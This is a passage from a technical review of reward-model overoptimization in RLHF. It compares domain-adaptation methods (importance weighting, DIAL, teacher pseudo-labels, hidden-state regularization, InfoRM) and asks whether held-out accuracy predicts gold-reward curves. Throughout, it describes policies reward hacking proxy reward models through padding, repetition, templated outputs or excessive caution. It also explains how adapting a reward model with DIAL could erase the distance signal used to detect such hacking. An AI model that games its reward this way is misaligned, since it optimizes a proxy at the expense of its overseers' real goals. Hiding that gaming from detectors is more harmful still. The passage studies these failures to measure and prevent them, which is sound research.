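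Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, retrain the reward model on the policy's own new responses, which come from the right distribution but have no labels. One version of their method treats two responses to a prompt as two views of the same thing and trains the reward model to keep the information they share. This is a little worrying because the responses can differ in quality, and a reward model has to detect that difference. The other version creates labels by sampling ten responses to each prompt and grouping those with the same meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response and a random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one.

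These labels agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator only 59% of the time, against 56% for labels taken straight from the old reward model's scores. The version with invented labels still raised a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's simulated win rate from 46.8% to 50.2%, and its win rate with human judges from 55.1% to 57.4%. With 805 test instructions, the difference with human judges is within sampling error. The preferred responses were longer on average, at 510 characters against 449, so the method may train the reward model to favor longer responses.

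Ackermann and colleagues ran both methods in their gold-model experiments, building their own version of the second because they found no public code.

| Task and policy | DPO | Weighted DPO (Zhou and colleagues) | PPO or GRPO | Invented labels (Lang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 57.1% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 72.8% |
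| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | Not run |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | Not run |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 60.8% |

According to the appendix, weighting consistently improved DPO, but in this table it helped in three settings and hurt in three. Both versions of DPO also got worse with longer training on the summarization task. The invented labels did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings, and in the one with three seeds their standard deviation was 9.7 points. OCRM's largest gain was a 28-point lead over PPO with Pythia 2.8B, but much of that lead is due to an unusually weak PPO run, and its lead over DPO there is about 11 points.

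Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's hidden states, the internal activations it produces while processing a response, into the reward model. A small attention module combines these with the reward model's own representation, giving the hidden states more weight as training proceeds. The method uses no new human labels. After each policy update, the module and the final scoring layer train on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen. An extra term in the loss widens the score differences between responses to the same prompt.

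On TL;DR, this raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6% with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the others. The reward model's accuracy on a separate preference dataset rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. Huang and colleagues also ran the kind of control that OCRM lacks. Updating the scoring layer in the same way but without the hidden states gave a win rate of 66.9% on TL;DR, well below the 75.3% with the reward model left unchanged. In a chatbot test, replacing the hidden states with random noise gave a win rate of 26.4%, against 30.2% for plain RLOO and 38.2% for the full method. The hidden states therefore seem to carry useful information.

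Their theory gives weaker support because it shows only that one upper bound on the error is lower than another. Their training curves plot rewards from the models being trained or used in training, not from a separate gold model. A reward model that learns from its own rankings could become more confident in its mistakes, and a rising score wouldn't show this. The final win rates are encouraging, but they don't show where gold reward would peak or whether the advantage would last under stronger optimization.

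### When the prompts change domain

None of these four groups withheld the labels of a target domain and then optimized a policy there. For importance weighting, the change is more than a matter of new data, because the prompt probabilities no longer cancel:

$$w = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{source}}(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}$$

The developer can still compute the last two factors if the initial policy wrote the source responses, but has to estimate the first from unlabelled prompts. For some shifts, the first factor is useless. Korean users write almost no English prompts, so nearly every English pair would get a weight close to zero, and no reweighting of English pairs can produce a Korean one. A shift from Reddit posts to news articles may leave enough overlap for reweighting.

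Even with overlap, the ratio can be very large for some prompts. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, offer a way to estimate such ratios. If θ is the ratio itself, they first estimate

$$\varphi = \frac{\theta}{\alpha\theta + 1 - \alpha}$$

which can't exceed 1/α and is therefore easier to learn. (Their α is the share of the target in the mixture, where Ackermann and colleagues use it for the share of the initial policy.) They then cut off the highest estimates and convert the rest back to θ. The cutoff is essential because the conversion magnifies errors. With α at one half, an estimate of 1.90 becomes a weight of 19, and an estimate of 1.95 becomes a weight of 39.

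The method approaches the right answer at close to the best possible rate if the weights aren't too heavy-tailed and the number of unlabelled examples grows fast enough with the number of labelled ones. These results are for regression, where each example has a numerical target, and nobody has yet extended them to reward models trained on pairs.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a further problem with text. A ratio between raw inputs has to account for every way the domains differ, including differences that don't affect the label. If news articles use more semicolons than Reddit posts, the weights will reflect that difference, which makes the estimates noisier even if the weights are exactly right. Jiao and colleagues therefore learn a compact representation from the source labels and estimate the ratio in that representation.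 Their bounds suggest that this greatly reduces the amount of data needed. For a moderately smooth ratio (smoothness 2 in their notation), halving the bound on the estimation error takes about 23 times as much data with 5 dimensions, and about $2^{52}$ times as much with 100.

A shared representation might create overlap between languages if English and Korean prompts on the same subject end up close together. But a representation learned from English labels could drop features that matter only in Korean, such as the level of politeness. The theory assumes that the representation keeps everything relevant to the label, and that the same representation leads to the same labels in both domains. The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants on six classification datasets, none of which involved preferences.

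A gold-reward experiment could test how well the estimated weights work, but it would be too easy in one respect, because a single gold model labels both domains by the same standard. Human readers may want different things from a summary of a news article than from a summary of a Reddit post, and no weighting of Reddit pairs can correct for that.

The experiment needs three proxies beside the oracle: one unweighted, one with prompt weights, and one with both prompt and policy weights. Prompt weights correct only for domain shift, so the second proxy's lead over the unweighted one should shrink if policy-induced shift comes to dominate, and the third should keep more of its lead. But combining the two ratios makes the weights more variable. If the experimenter has to flatten them as strongly as Ackermann and colleagues did, all three proxies will be almost the same reward model.

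## Testing domain-invariant, pseudo-labelled and regularized reward models

Reweighting can't help when the source and target domains don't overlap, as with English and Korean. A developer can instead train the reward model to represent both domains alike, use a larger model to label the target data, or limit what the reward model learns from the source data so that it picks up fewer patterns that fail elsewhere. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from labelled pairs or from policies tested once, at the end of training.

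### A critic that pulls two domains together

Wu and Choudhury call their method DIAL, short for Domain Invariant Alignment for Language. It needs labelled pairs from the source domain and unlabelled prompts and responses from the target. A language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma in their experiments, turns each prompt and response into an embedding z, a list of 2,048 numbers. Two small networks then read the embedding. The reward head produces the score, and the critic c learns to separate the domains by giving source embeddings higher values than target ones:

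$$\max_c \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[c(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[c(z)]$$

The critic could widen this gap without limit by scaling up its outputs, so a penalty keeps its slope close to 1. With a slope of at most 1, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of embeddings. This is the smallest average distance the source embeddings would have to move to match the target ones. If every English embedding were 3 units from its Korean counterpart in the same direction, the distance would be 3. KL divergence wouldn't work here because it is infinite or undefined when the two sets don't overlap.

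Training alternates between updating the critic to widen the gap and updating the language model to close it. At the same time, the language model and the reward head learn to rank the source pairs. If this works, good Korean answers end up near good English ones and get similar scores. Plots of the embeddings for one Korean dataset show this happening. Ordinary training left the preferred and rejected Korean answers mixed together, while DIAL separated them.

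### The bound and its missing term

Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound. Let ε be the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong response in a pair. Then

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} \le \epsilon_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{1}{2} K W_1$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the domains and K is the fastest rate at which the reward can change between inputs. DIAL reduces the first term by training on source labels and the second by closing the gap between the domains.

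The proof moves each source pair to a nearby target pair and assumes the same response is still better. Suppose two responses lie 4 units apart and a reward model with K = 1 scores them 4 points apart. The target domain is 0.1 units away, but people there prefer the other response. The source error is 1.8%, so the bound puts the target error at no more than 6.8%, when it is actually 98.2%. A correct bound needs another term for preferences that differ between domains, and unlabelled text isn't enough to estimate that term. The bound also multiplies the distance by K, which training doesn't limit.

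Wu and Choudhury describe a related failure themselves. The task is to pick the odd one out from five foods. In the source domain, each list has four fruits and a vegetable, so the vegetable is the right answer. In the target domain, each list has four vegetables and a fruit. A reward model could learn to prefer answers that are not fruit, which is always right in the source domain. Because both domains contain fruits and vegetables, the embeddings could align by category, leaving the critic little to tell the domains apart. The reward model would then be wrong every time in the target domain.

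This example is hypothetical, and their actual experiment with the task went better. They trained on one of five food groups, tested on another, and drew the odd item from any of the other groups. Average accuracy across all 20 combinations rose from 32% with ordinary training to 56% with DIAL, compared with 20% for guessing, and DIAL improved every combination. They suggest using more varied target data to protect against the "not fruit" shortcut.

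### Four transfers judged on labels

The main experiments compare DIAL with a baseline trained only on source labels and an oracle trained on target labels.

| Transfer | Measure | Baseline | DIAL | Oracle | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | Accuracy | 0.620 | 0.661 | 0.659 | All of it |
| Formal to noisy Reddit posts | Accuracy | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 | 57% |
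| 10 labelled examples to a full safety dataset | Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 49% |
| Short argument fragments to whole essays | Rank correlation with human grades | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 | 14% |

Matching the oracle across languages is less remarkable than it looks, because the Korean, Thai and Chinese texts are machine translations of the English dataset and keep its labels. In the next transfer, the formal posts are a language model's rewrites of the noisy ones. Preferences therefore can't differ between the domains in either case, which is the condition the bound leaves out. The safety transfer has no domain shift, since the ten labelled examples come from the same dataset as the unlabelled ones.

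Only the essays come from a separate dataset with its own grades, and on them DIAL closed about a seventh of the gap. Two simpler baselines that added a text-generation loss on source or target text did just as well, with correlations of 0.562 and 0.558. DIAL is probably most useful when the domains differ in wording but share content and standards.

None of the four transfers involves optimizing a policy, so they don't show whether the gains would last under optimization. Raychev and colleagues give a reason for caution, although their experiment covers only creative writing. Training on gold labels raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. Yet when they compared policies optimized against trained and untrained reasoning judges, the policies' gold ratings crossed late in the run.

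### Re-adapting the reward model during PPO

Wu and Choudhury's only optimization experiment deals with policy-induced shift. It uses XSTest, a set of questions that a model should either answer or refuse. Some of the questions only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The true reward is 1 if the policy answers or refuses as it should, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model classifies each response as an answer or a refusal.

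The DIAL experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO on 227 prompts for 20 epochs. After each epoch, the policy generated one new response to every prompt. DIAL then adapted the reward model, treating the original preference pairs as the source domain and the new responses as the unlabelled target. Over three seeds, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model, and the policy did better on a held-out set.

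This curve is encouraging, and it was measured under actual optimization. However, the adapted reward model also got extra training on the source pairs after every epoch, which might have helped even without the critic. A control that continued the same training with the critic switched off would settle this. The DIAL runs also halved their learning rates every five epochs, though the same schedule didn't help the baseline. The horizontal axis is training epochs, so the two policies may have moved different distances from their starting point by the same epoch. The true reward depends only on whether the policy answered, so a rambling answer scores as high as a good one.

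Aligning new responses with old ones could also make a reward model easier to exploit. Suppose the policy starts to pad its answers. The critic can then use padding to tell new responses from the training data, so the language model learns embeddings that don't encode it, and the reward head can't penalize it. The XSTest experiment couldn't have detected this problem, but a gold model that scores the quality of whole responses could.

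### Labels from a larger model

Pseudo-labels come from a model instead of people. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested them on three transfers. These went from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from answers to engineering questions to answers to cooking questions, and from responses to requests about cybercrime to responses to requests about violence.

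They trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, with supervised fine-tuning and five preference methods: PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO (which learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable) and ORPO (which adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning).

Their pseudo-labels rank every response from a teacher model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, above the response already in the dataset, without comparing the two. The teacher writes three responses to each target prompt. This ranking usually agrees with GPT-5 nano, the OpenAI model that served as judge, which preferred the teacher's response in 96.5% of sampled news pairs and 97.5% of cooking pairs. But because the teacher wrote every response labelled as better, a reward model trained on these pairs can rank them well just by recognizing the teacher's style.

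The table shows the results for Llama on news summaries. The win rate is the share of summaries that the judge preferred to the human-written reference. To measure diversity, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and subtracted their average similarity in meaning from 1.

| Method | Win rate, source data only | Win rate, pseudo-labels | Diversity, source data only | Diversity, pseudo-labels |
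|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1% | 83.4% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 58.1% | 78.5% | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 51.1% | 83.0% | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 35.3% | 82.4% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 80.2% | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The gains are large, and a control experiment suggests that they depend on target-domain data. Pseudo-labelled responses that the teacher wrote for news articles raised the news win rate of fine-tuning by 47 points and that of DPO by 20. Responses that the same teacher wrote for Reddit posts raised them by only 8 and 5 points. A tenth of the news pseudo-labels worked about as well as all of them.

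Part of it was a template that began "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argues or recommends. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed it, almost exactly the teacher's rate, compared with about 0.2% of human references and of summaries from source-trained models. Summaries of articles on food fads, a Greek island and video technology in football all took this form. The judge compares one summary at a time with its reference, so it can't penalize repetition across summaries.

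A gold reward model would also fail to detect a loss of diversity, because it too scores responses one by one. An experiment with pseudo-labels should therefore plot diversity beside gold reward. A loss of diversity also weakens best-of-n, since 16 nearly identical summaries leave little to choose from. The reinforcement-learning methods kept more diversity. Under PPO, it was 0.22 with pseudo-labels and 0.21 with source data.

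These results are weaker evidence about adapted reward models than the win rates suggest. Only PPO and GRPO use a separate reward model, and the pseudo-labelled runs first fine-tuned the policy on the teacher's responses. Fine-tuning alone produced the 83.4% win rate in the table. GRPO against the pseudo-labelled reward model then ended at 80.2%, so the reward model did not improve the final win rate. No preference method improved on fine-tuning for Llama in this transfer. In one safety run, OLMo gave acceptable responses to 95.6% of requests about violence after fine-tuning on pseudo-labels, but only 63.1% after further training with DPO on the same kind of data.

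Such drops are a reason to measure win rates throughout training, but Karouzos and colleagues measured them only at the final checkpoint of each run. A final win rate of 80% could come before, at or well after the peak, so their results can't show whether the advantage of pseudo-labels was growing or shrinking when training stopped.

*GRAM-R²* (2025) tested a self-trained reward model by tracking the scores of a separate oracle reward model during PPO. With the baseline reward models, the oracle's scores began to fall early in training while the proxy scores kept rising. The paper reports less overoptimization with its own model and attributes this to the reasoning the model writes before judging. The result is promising for self-training, but the curves can't separate its effect from that of the reasoning.

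### Keeping the language model's features

The reward head of an ordinary reward model starts with random weights. Early in training, its errors can distort features that the underlying language model learned from far more text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore kept the original language-model head and trained both heads on the same hidden states. The loss is

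$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

The second term trains the language-model head to make the preferred response probable, so the hidden states have to stay useful for generating text. Its weight α is normally only 0.01, and β, set to 0.1, controls the term's shape. The method needs no target-domain data and only one reward model.

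The idea comes from an adversarial problem, in which the reward model must fit the labels while an imagined policy does its best to earn a high score from it:

$$\min_\theta \Big\{ \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_\pi \big( \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\theta] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \big) \Big\}$$

The inner problem has an exact solution, and substituting it produces a text-generation loss like the one above. But the derivation applies to the policy that the reward model implies, and the practical method uses a separate head instead. The derivation therefore motivates the regularizer but doesn't guarantee robustness.

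The accuracy results are good. The table compares 2-billion-parameter reward models on held-out pairs from their training dataset (Unified-Feedback) and on HHH-Alignment, an outside test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In the frozen version, only the reward head was trained.

| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback, ordinary | Unified-Feedback, regularized | HHH-Alignment, frozen | HHH-Alignment, ordinary | HHH-Alignment, regularized |
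|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 66.1% | 69.0% | 68.8% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
| 40,000 | 68.8% | 71.5% | 68.6% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training did worse on the outside test than leaving the language model frozen, which supports the explanation that ordinary training distorts the model's features. Regularization helped more on the outside test than on familiar data at every size. On a second outside test, MT-Bench, the gains were smaller, at 2 to 4 points.

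For the gold-reward experiment, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 20,000 pairs, and the proxies had 2 or 7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues ran best-of-n on 1,000 held-out prompts, up to n = 405, which is a KL divergence of about 5 nats by the usual formula. Gold reward levelled off or declined past 4 nats (about n = 150) for some of the baselines, but kept rising for the regularized proxies. At 7 billion parameters, it reached about 1.5 with the regularized proxies, compared with 0.5 with the ordinary proxy.

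The difference was clearer under PPO without a KL penalty. The baselines' gold scores began to fall early in training, while gold reward under the regularized proxy rose along with the proxy score. When GPT-4o compared the final policies on 100 prompts, the regularized proxy's policy won 68% and lost 27% with the smaller proxies, and won 73% and lost 21% with the larger ones. The regularized proxy also held up when 25% of the labels were wrong. An ensemble that took the lowest of three scores failed badly in the smaller setting, where its policy answered a question about how to get a kite into the air by repeating the same two nonsense words.

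The advantage of regularization grew with optimization pressure within the tested range. The 7-billion-parameter comparison may exaggerate the advantage, because the gold model and the proxies all started from Mistral 7B models. A method that preserves pretrained features would also preserve what the proxy shares with the gold model. That could explain why the advantage was greater for the 7-billion-parameter proxies than for the 2-billion-parameter ones, which came from the Gemma family, but size alone could also explain it.

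The prompts for best-of-n and PPO came from the same dataset as the training pairs. The gold-reward curves therefore show resistance to policy-induced shift only on the training domain. Yang and colleagues measured only label accuracy on new domains.

Later tests have been less favorable. Wu and Choudhury used this kind of regularization as a baseline in their four transfers. It did better than ordinary training on essays, but worse across languages (0.609 against 0.620), on noisy posts (0.653 against 0.671) and with ten labelled examples (0.748 against 0.845). A badly chosen weight might explain these results, since Yang and colleagues found that an α of 0.1 was already too large. *GRAM* (2025), which proposes a generative reward model, also includes a regularized baseline, though not necessarily with the same regularizer. After PPO, the policy trained with that baseline had win rates of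 5.3% and 4.1% on two measures, compared with 6.8% and 5.8% for an ordinary generative reward model.

### An information bottleneck

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, took a different approach and limited how much information about a response could reach the reward. Their encoder turns each prompt and response into a normal distribution, with a mean and a spread for every dimension. A random draw s from that distribution goes to a small network g, which produces the score. Training minimizes

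$$-\log \sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) + \beta \Big( D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(s \mid x_w) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(s \mid x_l) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big] \Big)$$

where $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses with their prompt. The KL terms put a price on information. A dimension that always has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing, but it is pure noise. Moving its mean to 2 for a particular response costs 2 nats, which is worthwhile only if it helps predict the label.

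The bottleneck removes information that doesn't help predict the training labels, but it may keep information that is irrelevant to human preferences. For example, if longer answers usually win in the source data, it can keep length as a feature. It might also discard a feature that matters only in the target domain. No term in the loss refers to the target domain, so whether the method transfers has to be tested.

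Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM with a 7-billion-parameter gold model based on Vicuna, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and proxies of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 20,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, and in a second version of the dataset, 25% of the labels were flipped. Under PPO with the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, gold reward fell late in training as the proxy score rose, and the noisy labels made this much worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising on both datasets. A small KL penalty also made training with the ordinary proxy more stable, but penalties above 0.001 reduced its final gold reward, and no setting tested matched InfoRM.

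Miao and colleagues also ran PPO on instructions from Flan, a collection outside the proxies' training data. Final gold reward stayed fairly stable with InfoRM but dropped considerably with the ordinary proxy. Of the experiments on these methods, this one is closest to the test needed for domain adaptation, because it combines a gold model, unfamiliar prompts and reinforcement learning. But they report only the final gold reward for Flan, so the ordinary proxy may have reached a lower peak on the new prompts, or a similar peak before falling further. Scoring intermediate checkpoints would have distinguished these cases.

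Experiments with human preference data suggest that InfoRM's advantage shrinks in a new domain. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then used GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies. On familiar helpfulness prompts, InfoRM's policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 12.0%, a margin of 42.5 points. On AlpacaFarm prompts, which were new to both, the margin was 21.6 points. Against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, the margin was 29.5 points on the familiar prompts and 12.2 on AlpacaFarm. InfoRM still led in every case, and the margins may have shrunk because different prompts produce closer contests. Even so, a test on familiar prompts alone would have overstated the benefit.

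InfoRM also provides a warning signal that needs no gold scores. Miao and colleagues group the policy's responses into clusters $C_i$ in the bottleneck's space, measure the distance $d_i$ from each cluster's center to the nearest response from the initial policy, and add up

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

In one run with the ordinary reward model, this index jumped between steps 600 and 700, just as outliers appeared. GPT-4 classified most of those outliers as overoptimized, for example because they were repetitive or far too cautious. The reference points are the initial policy's responses to the same kind of prompt, so a domain shift alone shouldn't raise the index.

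A 2025 follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the initial policy's responses vary little. Reward-hacked responses again formed a distinct group, farther from the initial policy's responses. Re-adapting a reward model with DIAL therefore risks hiding reward hacking, because training that draws new responses towards old ones could erase the distance used to detect it.

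### What each method's tests have measured

All the gold-reward curves for these methods either use prompts from the same source as the proxy's training data or don't isolate the effect of the adaptation. In new domains, researchers have measured label accuracy or evaluated a final policy. The table also includes off-policy corrected reward modeling, the importance-weighting method, for comparison.

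| Method | Label accuracy | Policy endpoint | Full curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | New domains: higher accuracy in three transfers and higher rank correlation in the fourth | Same domain: higher true reward on held-out XSTest prompts | Same domain: true reward rose faster over PPO epochs, with no gold reward model |
| Teacher pseudo-labels | Not reported for the reward models | New domain: news win rates 20 to 47 points higher for Llama, usually with far less diversity | Not measured |
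| Hidden-state regularization | New domains: 2 to 8 points higher on two outside tests, but lower in three of four later transfers | Same domain: 68% and 73% wins over the ordinary proxy's policy | Same domain: gold reward kept rising under best-of-n and PPO while baselines flattened or fell |
| InfoRM | Not part of the main experiments | New domains: better final gold reward on Flan, and a GPT-4 margin about half that on familiar prompts | Same domain: gold reward kept rising under PPO, with clean and noisy labels |
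| Off-policy corrected reward modeling | Not reported for language models | Same domain: higher win rates than PPO | Same domain: its lead over PPO grew and then levelled off, with little evidence that the weights caused it |

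## Whether held-out accuracy predicts the curve

Adaptation methods probably lack gold-reward curves on new domains partly because the curves take so much compute to produce. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) needed about 8 minutes to score a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model on their benchmark, but two days on 16 GPUs for each PPO run. Training a policy is also a noisy way to judge a reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the result also depends on the training algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of compute. A quick measure that predicted the curve would avoid both problems, and held-out accuracy is the obvious candidate.

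### When accuracy would be enough

Accuracy would determine the whole best-of-n curve if the proxy's only flaw were independent, normally distributed noise and gold reward were normally distributed too. Wen and colleagues derive the relationship for this case and solve it numerically, but it also has a simple exact form. If the proxy ranks a share a of pairs correctly, its scores have a correlation with gold reward of

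$$\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

and best-of-n achieves ρ times the improvement that a perfect proxy would. An accuracy of 60% gives a ρ of 0.31, and 80% gives 0.81. Under this model, a rise in accuracy from 62% to 66%, about what DIAL achieved across languages, would increase the improvement in gold reward by 31% at every n.

Wen and colleagues found that real reward models didn't follow this relationship closely. They trained ten from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. Gold reward hardly fell under best-of-n when the gold model had clean training labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's labels were flipped. Yet some of the proxies in the second case were about as accurate as those in the first.

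### Why low error is no guarantee

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) has the subtitle "Low training error does not guarantee low regret", where regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy available. Wen and colleagues object that theoretical work of this kind assumes access to the true reward, which developers don't have. The true reward is available in a gold-reward experiment, so the theory applies there more directly.

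For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound from Tang and colleagues is

$$|\text{apparent reward} - \text{true reward}| \le C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the proxy's score and $r^*$ is the true reward. $D_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of prompts and responses in the proxy's training data, and $D_\pi$ is the distribution under the optimized policy. The coverage factor C is large when the policy often produces responses that were rare in training. The bound follows from writing the gap as an importance-weighted average of the proxy's errors, then using the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to separate the weights from the errors.

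Suppose the initial policy writes two kinds of response. Ordinary responses make up 99% and have true rewards between 0.5 and 0.7. The other 1% are flawed and have a true reward of 0. A proxy gives every ordinary response its true reward but gives every flawed one a score of 1. It ranks 98% of pairs correctly, and its root-mean-square error is only 0.1. A policy optimized hard enough against this proxy writes only flawed responses, for an apparent reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Flawed responses are now 100 times as likely, so C is 10, and the bound allows a gap of 10 × 0.1 = 1, which equals the actual gap.

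A second proxy could give flawed responses the lowest score but rank the ordinary ones at random. It would rank only 51% of pairs correctly, yet a policy that maximized its score would earn a true reward of at least 0.5.

For best-of-n, C is at most $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$, which is 1.5 at n = 4 and 22 at n = 1,000. Guaranteeing a gap of no more than 0.1 at n = 1,000 would require a root-mean-square error below 0.0045. The bound is weaker for reinforcement learning, where C is at least $e^{K/2}$ at a KL divergence of K nats. At 10 nats, C is at least 148, so the bound is uninformative unless the error is below 0.7% of the reward range.

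The error in the bound also differs from the error that developers measure. Tang and colleagues note that the bound's error generally can't be calculated from preference labels, because the labels record which response won and not how much either was worth. In a gold-reward experiment, the experimenter can calculate it after putting both models' scores on one scale. The experimenter should first subtract each model's average score for each prompt, since an error that is the same for every response to a prompt can't affect which response the policy learns to produce.

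### Correlations across many reward models

Gao and colleagues suspected that proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust, but found only weak evidence of this. Later studies compared more reward models and measured how well offline scores predict the quality of the optimized policy.

Wen and colleagues measured each policy's improvement as a share of the improvement from optimizing the gold reward directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched exactly, was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. These correlations are high enough to separate strong reward models from weak ones. But the ten models differed mainly in how many training labels were wrong, whereas an adapted proxy and its baseline differ in what they have learned to rely on. Accuracy may be less predictive when comparing those two.

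How well accuracy predicts performance also depends on the test prompts. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with performance on mathematics, while accuracy on each of the other four categories correlated with it at only 0.24 to 0.34. High accuracy in the source domain is therefore weak evidence about the target domain. Under PPO, even mathematics accuracy correlated at only 0.15 with mathematics performance, possibly because training on one kind of prompt affects the policy's answers to others.

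Wen and colleagues also varied which responses appeared in the test pairs. The most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO, presumably because PPO pushes the policy further and the proxy then has to rank better responses. A test set for an adapted proxy should therefore include pairs of good responses that are close in quality. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two helped only slightly, raising the correlation for accuracy from 0.64 to 0.67 under PPO.

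Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models on a benchmark that mostly requires picking the correct response out of four. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average performance on seven tasks under best-of-16. They then ran PPO with 17 of the reward models, starting from the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
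|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage as the policy, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately poor training labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

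The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but PPO against them barely improved the policy. Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores differed by 19 points and PPO results by about one. The best PPO result in that row came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.6. The last row is closest to domain adaptation, and its PPO results were also worse than the benchmark scores would suggest.

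These PPO results are also for the best checkpoints from several training configurations, so similar results mean similar peaks. They don't show whether quality fell soon after the peak with some reward models and held up with others.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained language models against selected reward models and measured their performance by human votes in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench, an earlier and widely used accuracy test, correlated negatively with the performance of the resulting language models.

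The benchmark from Frick and colleagues includes 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, enough for a short best-of-n curve. Many reward models selected worse programs as n grew. Best-of-32 reaches a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats by the usual formula, while the PPO-like runs of Wang and colleagues ended between 112 and 261 nats. Frick and colleagues nevertheless describe the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling as very similar to that of PPO.

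The benchmark also shows that an average can hide a failure in one domain. Two reward models, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, preferred the correct answer in 60% and 61% of pairs across five tasks, but in only 44% and 49% of programming pairs, worse than guessing. Gui and colleagues found that both models, among others, selected worse programs from best-of-2 onwards. Accuracy would have revealed these failures only if someone had looked at programming separately.

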